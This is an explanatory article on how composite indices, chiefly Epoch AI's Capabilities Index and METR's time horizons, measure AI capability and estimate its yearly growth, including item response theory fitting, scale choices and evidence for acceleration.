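# How fast general AI capability grows according to composite indices

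## What capability indices measure and what a growth rate needs

A capability index is a single number for how good an AI model is in general. Its publishers compute it from the model's results on many tests, or from many people's judgements of its answers. Several research groups, companies and universities publish these indices, mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. New models appear every few months, and an index lets a reader plot them all on one chart against time. The slope of that chart is the usual answer when investors, officials and ordinary users ask how much better AI gets in a year.

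### Why one test cannot answer the question

Most indices start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models. For several years the best known was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from astronomy to international law. Lee (2026) recounts its history in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. When MMLU came out in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32.4%, where guessing would earn 25%, and the newer GPT-3 led with 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the result. The benchmark had reached saturation, meaning that leading models scored so near the maximum that the test no longer separated them.

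MMLU scores rose by more than 42 points in three years, then by less than four in the next two. Judged by MMLU alone, AI would seem to have almost stopped improving in those last two years, even though reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer, arrived during that time, in September 2024.

Tests that are too hard can't distinguish between weaker models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much more capable. New benchmarks are often designed to be too hard for current models. Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, excludes problems that the best models could already solve when it was made. The leading score rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April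 2026, but points on that exam can't be converted into points on MMLU. A well-made test may remain useful for a while. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says that GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions created in late 2023, took about two years to saturate.

Individual benchmarks are also limited by what they cover. Ho and colleagues compared each model's score on individual benchmarks with the score predicted from its overall level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. A growth rate taken from a coding test would therefore reflect both general progress and particular companies' decisions to train for code.

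### Many results, one number

A composite index gets around these limits by combining many benchmarks or comparisons into one number per model. The simplest method is to average scores. For example, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, is a weighted average of scores on a set of benchmarks that changes over time.

The research institute Epoch AI fits a statistical model instead. For its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch assumes that each AI model has a latent (unobserved) capability and estimates it from the pattern of the model's test scores. Two models that took none of the same tests can still be placed on the same scale if other models' results link the tests they took. Epoch sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

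Users of the Arena website see two answers to the same question, without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings on a scale like the Elo system for chess players. Stanford University's AI Index, despite its name, is a yearly report with no single score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes it as following many benchmarks and noting when models reached human level on each.

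Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, even across subjects that look unrelated. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two possible reasons. AI models may have a single underlying general ability, comparable to what IQ tests measure in people. Or companies may work on every domain before each release, buying training data for each, which would raise the scores together without any deeper cause. A composite can summarise past results equally well under either explanation, but the difference matters for prediction. If a company stopped paying for progress in some domain, the pattern would break only under the second explanation.

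### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from three seconds to around 30 hours. They timed people on the tasks and recorded how often each AI model succeeded. For each model, they then fitted a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer: the log odds of success equal α − β × log₂(task length). At a 50% chance the log odds are zero, so the horizon is the length at which log₂(task length) equals α/β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the leading horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon describes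 task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in the human times, by contrast, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, so the doubling time does not change. An error that grew with task length would affect the doubling time more, but the available data did not allow a test for one.

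Long horizons are also hard to measure precisely. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks in the suite were too hard for the model. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026 it published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that models are weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

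### What a rate asks of its scale

Whether a yearly growth rate is meaningful depends on what the gaps between models' scores represent. Measurement theory distinguishes three cases that matter here.

An ordinal scale, such as positions in a sports league, gives the order of items but not the distance between them. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows why ranks are a poor measure of the speed of progress. Suppose a company has a model far better than any rival's. Releasing it in one go raises the top rank by one, but releasing a hundred small upgrades on the way to the same model raises the top rank by a hundred over the same period, which makes progress appear much faster.

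On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. For example, a rise from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 2°C to 3°C. A growth rate in points per year requires at least an interval scale. If a point near 140 represented more capability than a point near 110, ten points gained in 2023 and ten gained in 2025 would be different amounts of progress, and a straight line on the chart would not indicate a steady pace. Epoch AI intends the ECI to be an interval scale, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though critics object that the equal spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions.

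A ratio scale also has a true zero, a point at which there is none of the quantity left. "Twice as hot" makes sense on the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, but two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one, because the Celsius zero is just the freezing point of water. "Percent per year" needs a true zero too. The ECI doesn't have one, so its percentage changes depend on where zero is placed. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, the index rises from 130 to 150, or 15%. On the scale that Ho and colleagues first used, which has a different unit and sets zero at the difficulty of an easy benchmark called WinoGrande, the same method gives the same two models scores of 1.81 and 2.65, a rise of 46%.

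The change of scale affects comparisons between gaps much less. On the older scale, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 67% as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In the scores published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it is 64%. A change of units alone would have left the figure unchanged. The small difference comes from fitting the scores to different data.

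None of the composite indices has a true zero of capability. The ECI and Elo-style ratings have arbitrary zeros. An average of test scores is zero when a model gets everything wrong, but such a model can still have considerable ability, as GPT-2 would on FrontierMath. Time horizons come closest, since zero minutes is a real zero and one task can be twice as long as another. But a model whose time horizon doubles has not necessarily become twice as capable, and successive doublings may not be equal steps in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

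Whether progress seems to slow, hold steady or accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50% one year, 75% the next and 90% the year after. In percentage points, the gains fall from 25 to 15, so progress seems to be slowing. But the odds of success, the chance of getting a task right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, triple each time, from 1 to 3 to 9, so progress looks steady. The error rate first halves, from 50% to 25%, and then falls by a factor of 2.5, to 10%, which could be read as acceleration.

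Which reading is right depends on what the system is used for. The forum essay contrasts an autopilot, where removing the last rare failures is almost the whole job, with a machine for making scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero might be transformative. Statistical models like Epoch's use the logarithm of the odds, which rises by about 1.1 at each step of the example, so they would show a constant pace. An average of raw scores uses percentage points and would show a slowdown from the same results.

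### How analysts draw the line

Most published growth rates describe the frontier, the best score that any model has reached up to a given date. The usual procedure, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes as the default in earlier work by both Epoch and METR, is to go through the models in order of release and keep only those that scored strictly higher than everything before them. The second half of 2025 looks like this on the ECI, starting from the record that o3-pro set in June at 148.75:

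| Release date | Model | ECI | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Grok 4 | 147.42 | no |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | 150.00 | yes |
| 7 October | GPT-5 Pro | 150.33 | yes |
| 13 November | GPT-5.1 | 150.25 | no |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | yes |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.93 | no |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | no |

Epoch applied the rule to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, and 17 remained. The analyst then fits a least-squares line to the remaining models' scores against release date. The slope is the growth rate in index points per year. For time horizons, the analyst takes logarithms first, so that a straight line means a constant doubling time. METR's doubling time of seven months, for example, means that time horizons grow by a factor of about 3.3 per year.

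Counting only record-setting models makes the data sensitive to measurement error and release habits. GPT-5 Pro qualifies by a third of a point, although the uncertainty interval around its score runs from 148.0 to 152.5, and GPT-5.2 is excluded although its interval overlaps heavily with that of Gemini 3 Pro. An overestimated model also stays on the frontier until another model beats it, while an underestimated one is left out of the data. A company that releases many small upgrades adds more data points than one that releases a single large upgrade. Epoch therefore repeated its analysis with only the main numbered releases of three companies, and with daily values that carry the record forward or interpolate between records. Its broad conclusions held in every version.

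Epoch and METR don't use release dates when fitting their scores, so the straight line that appears when the scores are plotted against date is a finding in the sense that the method doesn't build it in. Epoch also tested eight possible shapes for the trend, from a constant slope to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and judged each by how well it predicted results for models released after the data used to fit it. On the ECI and on time horizons, several of the accelerating curves did well, too many for Epoch to name a precise growth rate.

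## How the Epoch Capabilities Index turns many benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI infers a model's capability from scattered test scores using a method that Ho and colleagues, researchers from Epoch and Google DeepMind, published in December 2025. Google DeepMind funded the work.

### The equation

One equation gives the score that an AI model should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, much as chess websites rate puzzles as well as players. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Its S-shaped graph is almost flat near 0 when x is far below zero, climbs steeply through the middle, and flattens out near 1.

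When capability equals difficulty, C − D is zero and σ(0) is one half. A benchmark's difficulty is therefore the capability at which a model should score 50%.

The slope, α, sets how fast scores change around that point and reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model goes from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short stretch of the scale, and the slope is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on coloured grids. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 ECI points, but their slopes differ.

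| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Near its midpoint, ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability much better than WeirdML does. A five-point difference in score there corresponds to about one ECI point, compared with about two and a half on WeirdML. But ARC-AGI saturates sooner, and WeirdML remains informative over a wider range of models. How much a result affects a model's ECI depends on how steep the benchmark's curve is at that model's level, and Epoch does not set the weights by hand.

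Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score rises in a straight line with its capability, unless the benchmark is so hard that the model gets 0% or so easy that it gets 100%. They chose the S-curve as a smooth version of this relationship. On real benchmarks, though, guessing can raise the bottom of the curve, and faulty questions can lower the top, as they do on MMLU.

The equation comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for educational testing. Examiners often need to compare students who took different tests, some harder than others. In that setting, C is a student's ability, D is the difficulty of a single question, and the left-hand side is the student's chance of answering it correctly.

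Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question. A model's average over the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, for example, enters as a single number. They did this because many benchmarks publish only overall scores, so requiring results for each question would have excluded much of the data. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would double its weight without adding any questions.

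### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model, A, has a score only on an easy test, and a new model, B, has a score only on a hard one. Their scores can't be compared until a third model, M, has scores on both tests.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | no score |
| Model M | 90% | 25% |
| Model B | no score | 75% |

Rearranging the equation shows that the distance between a model and a test, C − D, is the natural logarithm of the odds of success divided by α. In this example, both slopes (α) are 0.11. Model M's 90% on the easy test means odds of 9 to 1. The logarithm of 9 is 2.20, and dividing by 0.11 puts M 20 points above the easy test. Its 25% on the hard test means odds of 1 to 3, which puts it 10 points below that test. The hard test is therefore 30 points harder than the easy one.

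Model A scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scored 75% on the hard test, which puts its capability 10 points above that test's difficulty. The hard test is 30 points harder than the easy one, so B is 30 + 10 = 40 points above A, even though they have no test in common.

The equation also predicts the two missing scores. A should score about 4% on the hard test and B about 99% on the easy one. Running those tests would have added little information, because each model's score would fall on a flat part of the curve.

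The comparison between A and B in this example depends on M's scores. If M's developer had trained it specifically for the hard test and it had scored 50% instead of 25%, the hard test would seem only 20 points harder than the easy one, and B's lead over A would shrink from 40 points to 30 because of how another company trained its model. With many linking models, each one has less effect. The fit also has to estimate the slopes, which aren't known in advance, and this takes several models on each benchmark.

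Real models link benchmarks in the same way. In data that Epoch AI published with the index, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has an ECI of 142. It scores 78% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American high-school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. Because it has scores on both, it helps connect school-level tests with research-level ones.

### The data and the fit

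Ho and colleagues used benchmark results that Epoch had already collected. Epoch had run some of the benchmarks itself, with the same set-up for every model. It took the other results from outside sources, where the prompts and supporting software can differ between models. When a model had several scores on one benchmark from different settings, the team used the highest. They left out systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many agents for SWE-bench Verified, because these rarely have scores on other benchmarks and might look more capable than they are.

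Each model also had to have results on at least four benchmarks. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of it was empty. There were 255 unknowns: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Fixing two of them by convention, for reasons explained below, left 253 to estimate, with about five scores for each.

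The team used least squares, which looks for the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They added regularisation, a penalty that grows with the square of the estimated values, to discourage extreme ones. Without some such restraint, a model with perfect scores on all its benchmarks would have no finite capability estimate, because the S-curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. The calculation takes a few seconds and doesn't use a model's release date, its developer or the computing power used to train it.

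The paper's appendix names 39 benchmarks, one more than the fit used:

| Subject | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath, GSM8K, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME |
| Science and general knowledge | ARC Challenge, GPQA Diamond, MMLU, OpenBookQA, ScienceQA, TriviaQA |
| Language and common sense | Adversarial NLI, CommonSenseQA 2, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, SimpleBench, SuperGLUE, WinoGrande |
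| Programming, design and security | Aider polyglot, CadEval, Cybench, GSO-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal Bench, WeirdML |
| Computer use, research and games | Balrog, DeepResearch Bench, Factorio Learning Environment, OSUniverse, OSWorld, The Agent Company |
| Images and video | GeoBench, VideoMME, Visual Physics Comprehension Test |
| Long texts and writing | Fiction.LiveBench, Lech Mazur Writing |
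| Puzzles and mixed collections | ARC-AGI, BIG-Bench Hard, LiveBench |

That was the list in late 2025, and Epoch AI changes it from time to time. By mid-2026, its *Overview* reported 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and has added older ones to extend the scale to lower capability levels. The equation needs scores between 0 and 1, which rules out leaderboards that publish Elo-style ratings, such as WebDev Arena.

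Scores for the older benchmarks come from developers' own reports, and a developer may publish only the results that make its model look good. To counter this, Epoch also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which include bad results as well as good ones. This doesn't correct for developers training models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far those models trail the leading ones.

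### Where the 130 and the 150 come from

The worked example produced only distances of 20, 30 and 40 points, which don't determine whether model A should score 0 or 500. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D unchanged, and therefore the predicted scores too. The data don't determine the unit either, because doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes leaves every prediction the same. Infinitely many scales fit equally well, so someone has to choose one.

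Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, and fixed the unit by setting that test's slope to 1. A model at zero is therefore expected to score 50% on WinoGrande, and a model one unit higher is expected to score 73%. When they repeated the fit with other benchmarks in place of WinoGrande, the estimated capabilities changed very little.

Few people have a feel for WinoGrande, so for the public index Epoch rescaled the results around two familiar AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The 0.84 units between their scores in the paper become the 20 points between 130 and 150, so one unit is worth about 24 points:

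ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / 0.84

| | Capability in the paper | Converted to ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (difficulty) | 0 | 86.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 120.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 141.2 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 146.7 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150 |

The same formula converts the paper's frontier growth rate of 0.55 units a year to about 13 ECI points a year. Slopes get smaller when converted, because they measure change per unit and an ECI point is a much smaller unit. WinoGrande's slope of 1 becomes 0.042 per point, about half as steep as WeirdML's.

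The conversion only approximates the scores that Epoch AI publishes. Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change without new tests of that model. In September 2026, Epoch scored o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, which are 1.5 and 0.4 points higher than in the table.

The scale has no upper limit, and the leading models now score well above the upper anchor. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, more than the gap between the anchors. Epoch has said it may revisit the choice of anchor models.

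### How well the curve fits

Ho and colleagues compared each benchmark's actual scores with the equation's predictions using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. One number per model therefore accounts for most of the differences on the best-covered benchmarks, but a good deal of variation remains, partly because models have different strengths. The fit is harder to judge on less-covered benchmarks. For instance, CommonSenseQA 2 has few results, and most models cluster near the bottom on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

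These figures don't show that the S-curve is the right shape, because a straight line that stops abruptly at 0% and 100% fits about as well. Ho and colleagues tried both, and R² over the whole data set was 0.868 with the line and 0.864 with the S-curve. The two also did about equally well in cross-validation, which means holding back some scores, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting the missing ones. The shapes differ most near the ends, where a straight line that has reached 100% can't show any further gain but an S-curve can. The choice between them rests more on plausibility and convenience than on the data.

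The team also checked whether companies' attention to well-known benchmarks inflates the results. They split recent benchmarks by whether at least one leading laboratory had publicly reported a score on them, and estimated every model's capability separately from each group. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about 3 ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37, so the test gives no clear sign of inflation. It can't rule inflation out, because it covered only 19 benchmarks and a laboratory can train for a benchmark without ever reporting a score on it.

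The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them. For example, if a model with an ECI of 150 scores 5% on a new test, the test's difficulty would be about 164 with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's, or about 187 with one as shallow as WeirdML's. Low scores alone can hardly separate the two cases, so the difficulty remains uncertain until some model does well. Ho and colleagues think their fit tends to err on the high side, and their error bars for these benchmarks are much wider than for older ones.

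At the top of the curve, the same flatness makes a model's capability hard to measure precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified version of the ECI and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model known only to score 50% on that tier would have an estimated ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would imply 176, give or take 4. The curves behind these numbers are very rough, according to the essay, but any S-curve gives less precise estimates near its top. An index built this way therefore needs a steady supply of benchmarks that are neither trivial nor impossible for the best models.

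### The Bayesian version of November 2026

Least squares gives one best value for each unknown, and the uncertainty has to be estimated separately. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues moved a model's capability away from its best value until the total error of the fit had grown by 5%, and drew the error bar to that point. These bars are a reasonable guide to how tightly the data constrain a score, but the 5% cut-off is arbitrary, and a bar can't be converted into a probability that the true value lies inside it.

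The public index came with intervals that have a stated probability, 90%, but separate intervals are still a poor way to compare two models. Suppose two models' scores both depend mainly on one benchmark whose difficulty is uncertain. If that benchmark is harder than Epoch estimated, both scores are too low, and an error in the other direction makes both too high. The two models' intervals may therefore overlap almost completely even though one model is clearly ahead.

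On 4 November 2026 Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian method. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say its advantages are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparison between models. The equation is the same, but the calculation now yields a large collection of complete solutions, normally 4,000, each containing a plausible value for every capability, difficulty and slope. Solutions that match the observed scores well appear more often. A model's published ECI is its average across the collection, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

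The share of solutions in which one model has a higher capability than another gives the probability that it is the more capable model. If model B is higher than model A in 3,800 of the 4,000 solutions, that probability is 95%, however much their separate intervals overlap. The probability is only as reliable as the equation and its assumptions.

A Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which states how plausible different values are before seeing the data. Epoch chose an uninformative prior for capabilities and difficulties, treating every value from −50 to 50 on the raw scale as equally likely. Slopes must be positive, so a more capable model always has a higher expected score. Epoch estimates from the data how much slopes typically vary between benchmarks.

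Epoch AI also changed its assumptions about noise. With least squares, a five-percentage-point error counts equally anywhere on the curve. The new method uses a beta distribution, which is confined to the range 0 to 1, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. The expected noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically differ by five points from an expected 50%, they should differ by three points from an expected 90% and one point from an expected 99%.

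Epoch now includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. Previously, any four scores were enough. Once a model qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, including those near 0% and 100%.

The two anchors are still Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch rescales and shifts each of the 4,000 solutions so that these models score exactly 130 and 150. They therefore have no intervals of their own, and any uncertainty about the gap between them appears in the intervals of all the other models.

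A beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch replaces a score of 100% with 99.9% before fitting. Within two weeks of the change, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. Under the equation, on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% to one 44 points above it. Choosing one score over the other would barely affect a least-squares fit, because they are less than a tenth of a percentage point apart. But the beta distribution depends on the logarithm of the distance from 100%, and that distance differs tenfold. A model's other scores limit the effect, but the strongest models, which set the frontier, usually have the most scores of 100%.

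## What the Epoch index reports about yearly gains

Since late 2025, Epoch AI has published several growth rates for the ECI, ranging from 6 to about 16 points a year. Much of the difference comes from which models each analysis includes and what kind of line the analyst fits to their scores.

The equation behind the index can convert these gains into benchmark scores. If a model scores 50% on ARC-AGI, a model 14 points higher on the index should score about 95%, and one 6 points higher about 78%. Scores on WeirdML rise more slowly with index points, so the same gains would raise a score of 50% to only about 75% and 62%. The size of a point is arbitrary, so Epoch AI considers a rate in points per year meaningless by itself. A change in the rate does indicate faster or slower progress.

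### Three ways to draw the trend

Ho and colleagues fitted one straight line to the models that set a record on release. They found a gain of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points (11 to 16). One year's gain is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho gives the data cut-off as 17 November 2025, one day before the release of Gemini 3 Pro.

Part of the yearly gain comes from training new models with more computation. To isolate this part, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share a training recipe but differ in how much computation went into them. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier would still gain about 0.3 units a year, or 7 ECI points, if training computation stopped growing. The estimates from the three generations differ widely, so the plausible range is about 2 to 12 points.

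To test whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI fitted two straight segments, joined at a bend, to the 17 records set between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it. Ho and colleagues had also found a bend in April 2024, with slopes equivalent to about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year.

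A line with a bend has more parameters than a straight one, so it always fits at least as well. To allow for this, Epoch compared the two using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both, with an evidence ratio of 13.5 on the Akaike criterion and a Bayes factor of 5.7 on the Bayesian one. When Epoch resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on the Akaike criterion and 80% on the Bayesian one. This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but the size of the change is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval puts the later slope at 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one.

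In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, using only models that outscored every earlier model of the same type. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and is based on ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and is based on 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

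| Analysis | Period of the records | Shape of the trend | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | to November 2025 | one line | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues | to November 2025 | one line with a bend | 8.4, then 16.4 |
| Epoch AI | December 2021 to December 2025 | one line with a bend | 8.3, then 15.5 |
| Epoch AI | March 2023 to June 2026 | two separate lines | 6 (non-reasoning), 14 (reasoning) |

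### Why the rates differ

The starting date accounts for some of the difference. A single straight line through the 17 records in Epoch's bend analysis rises by 10.9 points a year. If the line starts at GPT-4, leaving out four records from December 2021 to March 2022, the slope is 12.7, close to the paper's 13. The early records are also the least reliable. Epoch accepted models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark scores, though every record-setter had at least four. The 90% interval for the first record, DeepMind's Gopher, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023, although it found that leaving them out did not change its conclusions substantially.

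A trend line with a bend can change slope but can't jump to a higher level. On the two separate lines, reasoning models started almost 5 points above non-reasoning ones in September 2024, a lead worth about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. A single bent line can only reach that height by turning upwards earlier. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. A bend in April 2024 is therefore weak evidence that anything changed in that month. Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

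Reasoning models don't account for the whole acceleration. In the September 2026 data, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 10 points in less than 11 months, ending with GPT-4.5. Leaving out GPT-4 raises the slope of the non-reasoning line from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, which makes the reasoning line 1.3 times as steep rather than 2.2 times.

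Including GPT-4, from March 2023, is reasonable because Epoch considers it the first true frontier model in its standard data. But GPT-4 was a large advance on earlier models, and a trend that starts just after a large advance tends to look slow. Its score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. With the other nine scores unchanged, moving GPT-4 from the bottom of that interval to the top would reduce the non-reasoning slope from 8.8 points a year to 4.7. The comparison between 6 and 14 points therefore depends heavily on GPT-4.

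### The April 2026 study

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, tested whether the acceleration appears outside the ECI and whether some other curve describes it better. It covered four measures of capability:

- The ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that extends the series back to March 2022.
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale.
- A mathematics index that Epoch built from answers to individual questions in MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, the OTIS Mock AIME and another collection, MathArena.
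- An index built in a similar way from WeirdML V2, with adjustments for guessing and for questions on which the best possible score is below 100%.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the capability score, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
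| Reasoning split | separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | a straight line, or a line with one bend if that does better on the Bayesian criterion |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

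A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates forecasting. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later scores. It then added one observation at a time to the fitting data, repeating the comparison after each addition. For the other measures, the first window ended between January 2024 and January 2025, late enough to give each curve at least four or five data points.

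Epoch calculated forecast errors over several periods but had decided beforehand to treat six months as the main one. A shorter period would hardly count as forecasting, and a longer one would leave too little data to check the forecasts against.

Epoch ran the comparison on record-setting models, the main numbered releases and both kinds of daily series, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

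Small differences in error can be due to chance, so Epoch removed single observations, or a tenth of the series at a time for the daily data, and checked whether a different curve then had the lowest error. Any curve that had a lower error than the overall best curve in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best. Epoch describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

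On the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, Epoch found strong evidence that progress since 2023 has sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Across the three measures, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. But for any one measure, several other accelerating curves also predicted well. It is therefore unclear whether progress has moved to a new steady pace or is still speeding up, and these possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

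The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to divide models this way before any reasoning model had come out. Epoch also warns that the division isn't clean, because around the same time companies began using more computing power when models answer questions and relied more on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. It's impossible to tell from the timing which of these changes made the difference.

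WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

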